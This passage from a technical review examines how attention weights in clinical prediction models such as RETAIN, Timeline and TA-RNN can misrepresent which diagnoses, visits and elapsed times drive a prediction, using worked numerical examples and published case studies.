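Choi and colleagues define contributions by keeping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ "fixed as the attention of doctors" and asking how the prediction changes with the input. In the model, however, both kinds of weight depend on the input. Deleting code B from the example and rerunning the model gives the GRUs a different second visit, so they compute new weights. For example, $\alpha$ might move from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.6) while $\beta$ stays the same.

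| | Original record | B deleted, weights fixed | B deleted, new α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | – | – |
| C | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Constant | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Logit | 0.44 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Probability | 61% | 51% | 45% |

Deleting code B lowers the logit by 0.66, although B's contribution is only 0.40. The deletion removes that 0.40, but it also lowers C's contribution by 0.46 and raises A's by 0.20. A doctor who wants to know whether the model would still have flagged the patient without B needs the last column, which requires running the model again.

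The two answers can even have opposite signs. If deleting B instead changed $\alpha$ to (0.1, 0.9) and $\beta_2$ to (0.95, 0.8), C alone would contribute 2.43 and the logit would rise to 0.53. Deleting B would then increase the predicted risk, even though B's contribution was positive.

In an extreme case, a code could determine the prediction and still have a contribution of zero. For example, a visit might have two codes, a routine consultation with the embedding (1, 0) and a dysrhythmia with the embedding (0, 1), and the output weights might be (4, 0). The dysrhythmia always contributes zero because the output weight for its only nonzero dimension is zero. But the GRUs still receive its embedding, and they could set the first number of $\beta$ to 0.9 when the dysrhythmia is present and to 0.1 when it is not. With a single visit, $\alpha$ is 1, so the consultation contributes 3.6 in the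 first case and 0.4 in the second. The contributions would add up correctly, but the explanation would attribute everything to the consultation. There is no evidence that a trained RETAIN model behaves this way, but its training rewards correct predictions and doesn't penalize such a solution.

This matters more the more the prediction depends on the weights, and in RETAIN it depends on them heavily by design. Choi and colleagues describe giving the computation of the weights "a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility". For example, the order of the visits can affect the prediction only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$, since the embeddings contain no information about order. In a variant they describe, the GRUs also receive the date of each visit, and the dates too affect the prediction only through the weights.

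Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, analyze linear models in which a neural network chooses the coefficients for each input. RETAIN is such a model, with $\alpha_j W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k])$ as the coefficient. Without further constraints, they argue, such a model is "no more interpretable" than any other deep network, despite its linear form. To keep the coefficients nearly constant for similar inputs, they penalize the difference during training between the coefficients and the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the input. RETAIN has no such penalty. Adding one would help more with measurements than with codes, because a code is either present or absent, and deleting it isn't a small change.

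*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about separate structures for contributions. Without explicit constraints, the values inside the network may depend on interactions between features, which can make the explanations unstable. In 2016, a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Choi and colleagues asked how a list of contributions from individual variables could identify the interactions common in medicine. RETAIN can learn interactions because the GRUs combine codes when they compute the weights. In the example, B raises C's contribution from 1.38 to 1.84. The list shows only 1.84, so a user would have to remove codes one at a time and in combination to discover the interaction.

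The glucose forecasts of De Bois and colleagues show how much the weights can change in practice. Their model, tested on twelve patients, receives glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses. When a patient eats or injects insulin, the contributions of the other variables at that moment drop to almost zero, while the moment just before the event contributes strongly. They interpret this as the model using the patient's state before the event. If so, the insulin entry also changes how much the glucose readings count, and its own contribution does not include that effect. To measure it, they would have to rerun the same forecasts without the insulin entry.

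The same gap affects one of the main conclusions of De Bois and colleagues. They conclude that the model does not use inputs older than an hour, since the contributions of these inputs were all close to zero. But the model's recurrent networks run forward in time, so an old reading can still affect the prediction by changing the weights of more recent ones. The contributions show only that old readings add almost nothing directly to the final sum. They also do not show that old readings are medically irrelevant, since other models in the same researchers' earlier work did benefit from a longer history.

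### The largest α does not identify the most important visit

Choi and colleagues recommend a shortcut for finding the important visits, which is to pick those with the largest $\alpha$. One problem is that a visit's contribution also depends on what $\alpha$ multiplies. If the only code in a visit has a value of 0.1 before it is multiplied by $\alpha$, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 gives the visit a contribution of 0.08. In the worked example, the first visit has an $\alpha$ of only 0.2 but contributes 0.20.

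Another NeurIPS reviewer of Choi and colleagues pointed out that the context vector depends only on the product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so multiplying one and dividing the other by the same number leaves it unchanged. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, meaning that different parameter values fit the data equally well. The following example has two visits and a one-dimensional $\beta$.

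| | Visit 1: α | Visit 1: β | Product | Visit 2: α | Visit 2: β | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First solution | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second solution | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Both solutions give the same context vector, prediction and contributions. But ranking the visits by $\alpha$ would select visit 2 under the first solution and visit 1 under the second.

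The softmax and the tanh limit this freedom only slightly. The softmax makes the $\alpha$ values sum to one, and the tanh keeps every $\beta$ value strictly between −1 and 1. For the products in the table, the $\alpha$ of visit 1 can therefore be anything between 0.10 and 0.92. With more dimensions, the largest product in each visit sets the lower limit for that visit's $\alpha$.

Because the same two GRUs compute the weights for every patient, a trained model can't use a new solution for each one, and some solutions are easier to learn than others. But the training objective doesn't require $\alpha$ to represent the importance of the visit and $\beta$ only the differences within it. This problem doesn't affect $\omega$, which depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through their product, so contributions are a better basis for ranking visits than $\alpha$.

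### Adding contributions up, and what cancels

To get a score for a visit, one can add up the contributions of its codes:

$$\sum_k \omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot v_j)$$

In the worked example, this gives 0.20 for the first visit and 2.24 for the second. Such totals are useful because the full list of contributions can be long. Patients in the Sutter data have about 54 visits with three codes each, so a complete record has more than 160 contributions. Unlike an attention weight, a visit's total can be positive or negative, and it includes everything the visit adds to the logit when the weights are held fixed.

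Summing contributions by visit can hide important codes, because positive and negative contributions cancel. In the made-up patient's November visit, the dysrhythmia (+0.9) and the anticoagulant (−0.3) added up to +0.6. If the anticoagulant had contributed −0.9 instead, the total would have been zero. A chart by visit would then make November look irrelevant, even though it contained the two largest contributions in the record. A developer can avoid this by showing each visit's positive and negative totals side by side.

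Cancellation also distorts averages over many predictions. A feature that adds 1 to the score in half of the cases and subtracts 1 in the other half has an average contribution of zero. De Bois and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that cases with extreme predictions dominate the average because their contributions are larger. They therefore take the absolute value of each contribution and divide it by the sum of all absolute values for that prediction:

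$$\omega^{AN}_{jk} = \frac{|\omega_{jk}|}{\sum_{j'}\sum_{k'} |\omega_{j'k'}|}$$

In the worked example, codes A, B and C have shares of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.75. These shares can be averaged without positive and negative contributions canceling, but they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. They also don't show the absolute size of the contributions. Contributions of 0.020, 0.040 and 0.184 would give the same shares, even though together they would barely change the prediction.

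Even a good average of a code's contributions describes the model's behavior in one group of patients and does not establish the code as a risk factor. *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture* (MRSA is a bacterium that resists common antibiotics) computes contribution scores for recurrent networks from gradients and warns against using such scores to infer risk factors in a population. The warning also applies to RETAIN, because its coefficient for a code differs between patients and even between visits.

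*RETAIN-Keras* (2018), a reimplementation by the US health-services company Optum, by default allows only positive contributions from the embeddings. Optum reports that this improved performance on a range of tasks. Contributions can then no longer cancel, but the explanation also can't show directly that a code lowered the risk. For example, an anticoagulant could still lower the score by drawing attention away from a dysrhythmia, but it would appear in the explanation with a zero or a small positive contribution. Charts of RETAIN contributions may therefore mean different things depending on which implementation produced them.

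### The heart-failure patient

Choi and colleagues illustrate the contributions using the record of one heart failure patient from their test data. For most of the record, which covers almost a year, the patient had skin problems: a skin disorder, a benign growth and the removal of a skin lesion. At later visits, the patient had a cardiac dysrhythmia, heart valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis, which narrows the arteries that supply the heart. Choi and colleagues ran RETAIN on the original record and on two altered versions.

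| Record | Predicted risk of heart failure | Change in the logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24.74% | – |
| Same visits in reverse order | 9.0% | about −1.2 |
| Original order, with two kinds of drug added | 21.65% | about −0.17 |

In the original record, the heart conditions in the recent visits have large positive contributions, and the early skin codes contribute little. A doctor would expect this, so the explanation is plausible. However, a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Choi and colleagues asked why the skin disorder and the removal of the lesion had more negative contributions in the more recent visits. In the formula, a larger $\alpha$ for recent visits would magnify every contribution in them, including slightly negative ones. This would partly answer the question by explaining why the contributions became more negative, but not why a skin disorder should lower the predicted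 risk of heart failure.

The reversed record puts the heart conditions first and the skin problems last. The heart conditions still contribute positively, but less than in the original order. The test shows that RETAIN's prediction depends on the order of the visits, whereas a logistic regression on code counts would give both versions the same risk because they contain the same codes. It doesn't show that the individual contributions are right. To check them, Choi and colleagues could have deleted one code at a time and compared each change in the logit with the code's contribution.

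For the third version, the developers added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, both used to treat dysrhythmia, from day 219 onward. The drugs had negative contributions. They also reduced the positive contributions of the valve disease and the dysrhythmia in the last visit, although those two diagnoses had not changed. The fixed-attention formula leaves out this second effect. The drop of 0.17 includes both the drugs' own contributions and their influence on the weights of the heart conditions, which can't be seen from the drugs' contributions alone.

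Choi and colleagues write that the lower risk suggests that proper medication can help the patient. The experiment can't support this conclusion, because it changed the record and not the treatment. RETAIN learned from the records of patients whose doctors chose their drugs. Patients who received anticoagulants may have differed in many ways from those who did not, for instance by seeing a cardiologist more often or having a milder condition that was caught early. If such patients developed heart failure less often, the model would learn a negative contribution for the drug even if the drug had no effect on the heart. The edited record also lacks the other visits, tests and diagnoses that real treatment would probably have led to.

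The sign of a contribution can mislead. De Bois and colleagues recount the well-known case of a model, trained on hospital data, that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals tended to treat patients with asthma first, so fewer of them died. A negative contribution for asthma would have described that model accurately, but a doctor who took it as medical advice might have sent the patients at greatest risk home. Contributions are useful for finding errors like this one, as long as the reader treats them as descriptions of the model.

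The NeurIPS reviewers of Choi and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much the case study showed. One wrote that the method "also shows interpretable results", both over time and for medical codes. Another objected that only one person was involved and that there was no comparison with a simple interpretable model such as logistic regression. A third called the evidence "only anecdotes" and asked whether people had found RETAIN's predictions easier to interpret, and whether the model had been tried on data where the truth is known. That reviewer also questioned the emphasis on recent visits, since the risk of diabetic complications often depends on how long a patient has had diabetes. RETAIN doesn't force recent visits to have larger weights, so it could learn such a pattern. But "diabetes for ten years" isn't a code in any visit, so it can't have its own contribution.

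Choi and colleagues describe a less successful example in the notes published with their code. On MIMIC-III, RETAIN predicted death with an AUC above 0.8, but "the interpretations are not super clear", and they doubted that tuning the model would help much. Only about 7,500 patients in those data had more than one hospital stay, and most of these had just two, so $\alpha$ had few visits to weight. Choi and colleagues also mention that perinatal jaundice was highly correlated with mortality. This is a diagnosis in newborns, so the model may have been using the code as a sign of the patient's age. The code's contribution would correctly show that it affected the score, but the doctor would have to work out why.

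## How elapsed time enters the weights: Timeline and TA-RNN

The made-up patient's three visits were 145 and 169 days apart. The recurrent networks described so far would make the same prediction if all three had taken place within a fortnight, because they receive the codes and their order but no dates. Visits in real records are very unevenly spaced, and Bai and colleagues describe long periods with few visits and short bursts with many. How long a diagnosis stays relevant also depends on the condition. Influenza that cleared up a year ago is less useful for predicting a patient's next hospital stay than heart failure from the same month. Developers have added dates to attention models at several points in the calculation, and this choice affects what the resulting weights mean.

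### The date as an extra input

The most common remedy for irregular visits, according to the review *Time Series Prediction using Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2021), is to append the time between visits to the network's input. Choi and colleagues describe a version of this for RETAIN. They append one number, the timestamp $t_j$, to each visit's embedding before the two GRUs process it:

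$$v'_j = [v_j; t_j]$$

The GRUs compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from $v'_j$, but the context vector is still a weighted sum of the original embeddings $v_j$. RETAIN's split of the logit into contributions therefore remains exact, but it has no separate term for time. A doctor can see that a dysrhythmia contributed +0.9, but to see what it would have contributed six months earlier in the record, someone has to change the date and run the model again.

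For the timestamp, Choi and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of days since the patient's first visit. This raised the AUC for heart failure by 0.003 without further tuning, a small gain compared with their reported standard deviation of about 0.008. The logarithm may have limited the gain, because it rises by 0.69 between day 10 and day 20 but only by 0.03 between day 300 and day 310, so a ten-day gap late in the record barely changes the network's input.

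### Timeline: a gate for each code

Timeline predicts which of 18 broad disease groups the main diagnosis of a patient's next hospital stay will fall into. Bai and colleagues trained it on two datasets of insurance claims from older US patients diagnosed with breast cancer between 2000 and 2010. The first covers 45,104 patients and has only hospital stays, about 3.5 per patient. The second covers 93,123 patients and also includes outpatient and doctor's visits, about 64 per patient.

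The calculation starts inside a single visit. A code can mean different things in different company (sepsis, for example, has many causes and can damage the kidneys or the nerves), so Timeline gives each code a context vector that mixes in the other codes of the visit. For codes $n$ and $x$ with embeddings $e_n$ and $e_x$, it computes

$$\alpha_{nx} = \mathrm{softmax}_x\!\left(\frac{(W_Q e_n)^\top (W_K e_x)}{\sqrt{a}}\right), \qquad g_n = \sum_x \alpha_{nx}\, e_x$$

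The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned, and $a$ is the length of the vectors they produce. The weight $\alpha_{nx}$ sets how much code $x$ contributes to the context vector of code $n$, and the weights for each $n$ sum to one. This stage does not use dates.

Time enters through a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each code:

$$\delta(c, \Delta t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_c - \mu_c \Delta t))}$$

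Here $\Delta t$ is the number of days between the recorded visit and the visit to be predicted. Each code $c$ has two learned parameters, $\theta_c$, which sets the height of the gate at zero days, and $\mu_c$, which sets how fast it falls. Every code starts training with $\theta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, which gives the following gate values.

| Days before the predicted visit | $\theta - \mu\Delta t$ | Gate δ |
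| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 100 | −9 | 0.0001 |

Training then changes each code's curve separately. A code that appears in few records gets few useful updates, so its final curve may reflect these starting values more than the disease.

The visit vector is the sum of the context vectors, each multiplied by its code's gate:

$$v_j = \sum_n \delta(c_n, \Delta t)\, g_n$$

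Bai and colleagues chose separate gates over a softmax so that the model can give little weight to an entire visit. Softmax weights within a visit always sum to one, even if the visit was ten years ago, whereas the gates for an old visit can all approach zero. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the visit vectors, and a softmax layer converts its state at the latest visit into probabilities for the 18 groups.

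Timeline measures $\Delta t$ up to the future visit, so it needs the date of that hospital stay before it can predict the reason for it. In the experiments, this date comes from the records. In practice, a doctor would have to choose a date, or try several and see how the likely reason changes, which Bai and colleagues present as a useful way to plan prevention. Timeline does not estimate how likely the patient is to be in hospital on the chosen date.

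An old visit can also fade after it passes the gate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) object in *ConCare* that Timeline's LSTM can quickly forget what the gates let through. The equations support this, because at the latest visit the backward half of the LSTM state has processed only that visit, so earlier visits reach the prediction only through the forward chain. A heart failure code from a year ago may have a gate of 1 and still leave little trace after thirty more visits. Its curve shows how much of the code enters the LSTM, but not how much the LSTM then discards.

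### The weight on a code

To explain a prediction, Bai and colleagues insert the formula for $g_n$ into the visit vector and collect everything that multiplies the same embedding:

$$v_j = \sum_n \delta(c_n, \Delta t) \sum_x \alpha_{nx} e_x = \sum_x \phi(c_x)\, e_x, \qquad \phi(c_x) = \sum_n \delta(c_n, \Delta t)\, \alpha_{nx}$$

The code weight $\phi(c_x)$ multiplies the embedding of code $x$ when the embedding enters the visit vector. This weight combines the gates of all codes in the visit. Suppose a visit has two codes, heart failure with a gate of 0.9 and influenza with a gate of 0.1.

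| | Gate | Attention to heart failure | Attention to influenza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context vector of heart failure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Context vector of influenza | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Code weight φ** | | **0.29** | **0.71** |

Influenza has the larger weight, even though its own gate is nearly closed, because it enters through the context vector of heart failure. If heart failure were removed from the visit, influenza's weight would drop from 0.71 to 0.1. A code's weight therefore follows its own time curve only when the visit contains no other codes.

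RETAIN's $\omega$ is a share of the logit. Timeline's $\phi$ is a code's weight in the visit vector, which an LSTM then transforms, so it is not a contribution in RETAIN's sense, even though Bai and colleagues write that a code with a large $\phi$ "contributes to the final prediction". Like Dipole's weights, the $\phi$ values have no sign, and they are the same for all 18 probabilities. They also don't account for the length of the embedding, so a code with half the weight of another but an embedding twice as long adds just as much to the visit vector.

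### The published patients

Bai and colleagues illustrate the weights with two synthetic patients, built to resemble those in the claims. The first has five visits, and Timeline predicts a hospital stay for a tumor with a probability of 0.99. The two oldest visits, 298 and 185 days before the prediction, have weights of almost zero. The largest weights are for breast symptoms 26 days before (1.74) and breast cancer 8 days before (1.87), which are sensible reasons for the prediction. The weight of 0.60 for an influenza vaccination 10 days before is harder to justify, and it does not show how the LSTM used the vaccination.

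Most of the other weights are zero. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model ignores those codes, but a code with zero weight can still raise the weight of another code. In the breast cancer visit, breast cancer has a weight of 1.87 and the only other code, an office consultation, has a weight of 0. A code's own gate can contribute at most 1 to its weight, so at least 0.87 of the breast cancer weight must have come through the consultation's gate.

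For the second patient, Timeline predicts a disease of the muscles, bones or connective tissue, with a probability of 0.67.

| Days before | Codes and printed weights | Sum | Codes in the visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 153 | chronic ischemic heart disease 1.0, spinal stenosis 1.0, hypertension 0, office visit 0 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 143 | obesity 0, tear gland disorder 0, eye exam 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 82 | pathologic fracture 1.94, spine X-ray 1.74, hypertension 0 | 3.68 | 3 |
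| 18 | special examinations 0.30, metabolic panel 0.02, hypertension 0, blood count 0 | 0.32 | 4 |

Again, the codes with large weights mostly fit the prediction. But the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a code raised or lowered the probability. In the oldest visit, spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal) and heart disease both have a weight of 1.0, although the first presumably raised the probability of a bone or muscle disease and the second may have lowered it.

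The visit 82 days before does not agree with the formula. For each code $n$, the attention weights $\alpha_{nx}$ sum to one, so the code weights of a visit must sum to the same total as its gates:

$$\sum_x \phi(c_x) = \sum_n \delta(c_n, \Delta t) \sum_x \alpha_{nx} = \sum_n \delta(c_n, \Delta t)$$

No gate exceeds 1, so the weights of a visit cannot sum to more than its number of codes. This visit has three codes, but its printed weights, 1.94464, 1.739 and 0.0, sum to about 3.68. Bai and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. All the other visits of both patients stay within the limit.

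Bai and colleagues' third example is a better test because it changes an input and records the effect on the output. The patient has two visits with one code each: breast cancer $t$ days before the prediction, and high cholesterol 10 days before. They varied $t$ from 11 to 160 and kept everything else fixed. Timeline confidently predicts a tumor when $t$ is up to about 60, and predicts a disease of the circulatory system with equal confidence when $t$ is beyond about 80. Since each visit has only one code, the code weight equals the gate, and the prediction changes because the breast cancer code's gate closes.

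This shows that the prediction depends on the date, but not that the dependence is medically right. A real patient being treated for breast cancer would usually have the code repeatedly in her claims, so a record with a single mention months ago is unusual. Timeline may have learned that patients whose last cancer code is 80 days old have mostly finished treatment, but few doctors would conclude from the same record that cancer was no longer a likely reason for a hospital stay.

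### What the learned curves describe

Bai and colleagues show the trained gates of six codes.

| Code | Learned gate |
| --- | --- |
| Acute epiglottitis (a throat infection) | close to zero after about 10 days |
| Influenza | close to zero after about 20 days |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver | falls slowly, close to zero after about 100 days |
| Breast cancer | falls slowly, close to zero at about 100 days |
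| Congestive heart failure | rises quickly to 1 |
| Hypertension | starts low and falls fast |

The two infections fade fastest, as a doctor would expect. The curve for heart failure can rise because Bai and colleagues allowed $\mu$ to be negative. They interpret the rise as a sign of a serious chronic disease whose influence is high whatever the date. Hypertension is also chronic, but its influence fades quickly. They explain that so many patients have hypertension that the code does little to predict the reason for a hospital stay. This is reasonable, but it means that the curves show how long a code helps to predict the main diagnosis of the next hospital stay among older women and men with breast cancer, rather than how diseases progress. Cirrhosis, for example, persists beyond 100 days even though its code loses influence.

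The formula also limits each curve to only rising or only falling, so it can't represent a complication that typically appears three months after an operation. Each code has one curve for all patients, so mild influenza gets the same curve as influenza that put the patient in intensive care. The six curves come from a vocabulary of thousands of codes, and Bai and colleagues do not report how often the curves of chronic diseases fall more slowly than those of acute ones.

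### TA-RNN: the gap added to the features

Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024), in *TA-RNN*, return to a structure close to RETAIN's, with one weight per visit and a vector of weights within each visit. They write that the effect of giving RETAIN the time as an extra feature remains unassessed, although Choi and colleagues had reported the gain of 0.003. Their own model turns the time since the previous visit, $e$, into a vector of sines and cosines and adds it to the visit's features:

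$$z_j = x_j + TE(e_j), \qquad TE(e)_i = \begin{cases} \sin\big(e / E_{\max}^{2i/d}\big) & i \text{ even} \\ \cos\big(e / E_{\max}^{2i/d}\big) & i \text{ odd} \end{cases}$$

$E_{\max}$ is the longest gap in the data and $d$ is the length of the vector. A single recurrent network processes $z_1$ to $z_t$, and its states $h_j$ give the weights:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\alpha h_j + b_\alpha), \qquad \beta_j = \mathrm{softmax}(\tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)), \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot z_j$$

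The first softmax runs over the visits and the second over the positions within one visit. A small network with a ReLU layer then combines $c$ with demographic data and computes the risk.

In TA-RNN, as in RETAIN, $\alpha_j$ multiplies a vector from visit $j$ alone rather than a hidden state that mixes information from several visits. In the main experiment, each position of $\beta_j$ corresponds to one of 19 features, such as the score on a memory test, so $\beta_j$ weights the features directly, unlike in RETAIN.

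TA-RNN applies its weights to the sum of each feature and a time term. At the first visit the gap is zero, so the time embedding adds $\sin 0 = 0$ to the features in even positions and $\cos 0 = 1$ to those in odd positions. If a test in an odd position has a standardized score of 0.4, TA-RNN multiplies the test's weight by 1.4, of which 1 comes from the time embedding. If the same test were in an even position, TA-RNN would multiply its weight by 0.4.

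The tanh and softmax around $\beta$ also limit how far the weights can differ. The tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so after the softmax the largest weight in a visit is at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the smallest. With 19 features, every weight lies between about 0.007 and 0.29, so TA-RNN can't give a useless feature a weight of zero or a decisive one a weight of 0.9. All the weights are positive, and because of the ReLU layer, the output can't be split exactly into contributions from each feature, as RETAIN's can.

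The main task was to predict whether patients with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking short of dementia, would have Alzheimer's disease at their next visit. Al Olaimat and Bozdag used data from 1,169 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a US research cohort. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but emphasizes recall. They also trained versions of the model with one component removed.

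| Previous visits used | Without time embedding | Without attention | Full TA-RNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.851 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| 6 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

The time embedding improved the score in every case, but by only 0.007 to 0.015, less than the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. Removing attention made almost no difference. In most comparisons, the full model was not significantly better than an earlier one from the same researchers, which handles time just by including the patient's age at each visit. The researchers repeated the comparison on 6,118 patients from another US database, with models trained on nine features that both sources share, and TA-RNN again had the best F2 score in all but one case. For predicting death on MIMIC-III, TA-RNN had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.731 for RETAIN. That test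 provides little evidence about the effect of elapsed time, since 70% of the patients had only two visits and therefore a single gap.

Al Olaimat and Bozdag explained the Alzheimer's predictions by averaging the weights over the test patients. In the model with six previous visits, the last two had the largest visit weights for most patients. The features with the largest weights were two tests of memory and thinking, a rating of dementia severity and a questionnaire about daily activities. A specialist would look at the same features, so the explanation is plausible. But the weights don't show whether a good or a bad test score drove a prediction, and the researchers did not remove the four features to see whether the predictions changed.

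### The 2026 successor and its disease scores

*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) extends TA-RNN to diagnosis codes. The paper describes TA-RNN as weighting only visits, but TA-RNN also weights features. The new model builds each diagnosis embedding from SNOMED CT, a standardized medical terminology, by combining a language model's vector for the text description with a vector derived from the network of relations between SNOMED concepts. These embeddings stay fixed during training on patient data. The model then averages the embeddings in each visit, adds a time embedding, and applies a bidirectional GRU and attention.

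Jafari and colleagues report that their model predicts death on MIMIC-III with an AUC of 0.82, against 0.73 for TA-RNN. Most of the gain came from the medical embeddings, since removing them lowered the AUC to 0.75. Removing the time embedding lowered it to 0.80, a drop as large as the standard deviation across five training runs (0.02).

The explanation gives each disease $d$ in visit $t$ a score, and adds up the scores over the visits:

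$$C_d(t) = \alpha_t\, \lVert e_d \rVert, \qquad S_d = \sum_t C_d(t)$$

$\lVert e_d \rVert$ is the length of the frozen embedding. The formula omits $\beta$, the output layers and any sign. Since $\alpha_t$ is the same for all diseases in a visit, their ranking within the visit depends only on the lengths of their embeddings, which Jafari and colleagues built without any data on deaths. If the embedding for pneumonia has length 10 and the one for a sprained ankle has length 12, the sprained ankle will score 20% higher whenever a patient has both at the same visit, no matter what the model has learned about mortality.

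Several of the published findings follow from this formula. Diseases recorded at many visits collect more visit weights, so chronic conditions tend to score high. Two diseases that appear at every visit always have the same "progression", because both scores rise and fall with $\alpha_t$. Jafari and colleagues divide each patient's scores by the highest one and label everything above 0.70 as severe. The top disease then always scores 1, so every patient is assigned at least one severe disease, including patients with a very low predicted risk. They write that the explanations come from within the model, "ensuring faithfulness". The visit weights come from the model, but the differences between diseases in the same visit do not depend on anything the model learned from patients.

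### Decay on the score or on the weight

Other models build elapsed time into an attention weight, and the effect depends on whether they do so before or after the softmax. Suppose two old visits have attention scores of 2 and −2, and a developer wants to reduce the influence of both with a decay factor of 0.1.

| Visit's score | Exponential without decay | Score multiplied by 0.1 | Exponential multiplied by 0.1 |
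| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the score moves it toward zero, where its exponential is 1, so the visit with the negative score gains influence as it ages. Multiplying the exponential reduces both visits by the same factor, which is equivalent to adding about −2.3 to both scores.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling*, use a transformer and multiply the attention score by a decay factor. This factor follows a learned curve that, unlike Timeline's, can both rise and fall. Removing the time component lowered the AUC for nine diagnoses in MIMIC-IV by 0.017 to 0.039, a much clearer benefit than in the RETAIN and TA-RNN experiments. They report fast decay for acute conditions and slow decay for chronic ones, but this result differs from Timeline's because all recorded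 codes share one curve, which changes when the researchers adapt the model to a new prediction task. For instance, the curve for kidney injury shows how much the model uses older records to predict that condition, rather than how long a recorded kidney injury matters.

ConCare, whose developers criticized Timeline, works with laboratory values. Ma and colleagues gave each type of test its own GRU and a learned number that divides its attention scores, more strongly for older results. After training, this number was high for creatinine and potassium, which change quickly, and low for body weight and albumin, which reflect longer-term nutrition. Ma and colleagues interpret a high number to mean that only recent values matter, but the number also divides the latest value's score, so a very high one makes all the weights nearly equal. As in TA-RNN, a tanh before the softmax keeps the largest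 weight below about 7.4 times the smallest, so an old result can't fade out as it can in Timeline.

*EHRAdapt* (2026), which adapts pretrained language models to health records, uses an additive version. It sorts the time between two events into 16 ranges and adds a learned constant for each range to the attention score. According to the survey *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, the ATTAIN model instead multiplies the finished attention weight of each past event by a decay function. The survey describes the resulting weights as a map of exactly which past events drove a prediction. However, ATTAIN applies them to the memory vectors of an LSTM, which mix events much as Dipole's hidden states mix visits.

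*HgbNet* (2024), which predicts hemoglobin levels, has three attention components, one of which computes its visit weights from elapsed time alone. This component assigns the same weights to any two patients with the same visit dates, regardless of what happened at the visits.

Developers disagree about how strongly to favor recent visits. *Time-Guided High-Order Attention Model of Longitudinal Heterogeneous Healthcare Data* (2019) compares four fixed functions of elapsed time. The model did worst with no decay and best with the slowest of the three decaying functions. After five units of time (years for MIMIC-III), that function is still at 0.49, while the other two decaying functions are at 0.35 and 0. *DeepMPM*, a model for predicting death, does not use RETAIN's reverse order because it lowered accuracy in a preliminary experiment. Its developers suggest that a chronic disease can threaten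 a patient for many years, so the latest records don't always deserve the most attention.

Li, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Capture Timing-Attention of Events in Clinical Time Series*, use "timing attention" in a different sense, to mean how tightly the timing of an event, such as a third round of chemotherapy, clusters across a group of patients. They computed it for 3,276 patients with breast cancer, on a time scale that their model learns. A high value means that many patients reach the event at a similar point in their illness. Because it describes the group, it can't explain why a model gave one patient a high risk.

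## Other designs that score single features

RETAIN and Timeline both score single codes, but they apply their weights at different points in the network. Some other designs weight the codes in a visit and then the visits, some weight raw measurements before a recurrent network processes them, and a few score pairs of features. How well a score explains a prediction depends largely on the calculations between the weight and the output.

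### Weighting codes, then visits

Hierarchical attention comes from document classification, where a network weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences. Sha and Wang (2017) used it in *Interpretable Predictions of Clinical Outcomes with An Attention-based Recurrent Neural Network* to predict death from the diagnosis codes in MIMIC, treating codes as words and visits as sentences. Their model appears as GRNN-HA in later comparisons.

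In the general form of this design, one recurrent network runs over the codes of visit $j$ and produces a state $u_{jk}$ for each code. A weighted sum of these states gives the visit vector $s_j$. A second recurrent network runs over the visit vectors and produces the states $g_j$, which a second set of weights combines into the context vector:

$$s_j = \sum_k \gamma_{jk}\, u_{jk}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j$$

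The code weights $\gamma_{jk}$ sum to one within each visit, and the visit weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one over the record. Multiplying them gives each code a score, $\alpha_j \gamma_{jk}$. These scores also sum to one over the record, but that alone does not make them shares of the prediction.

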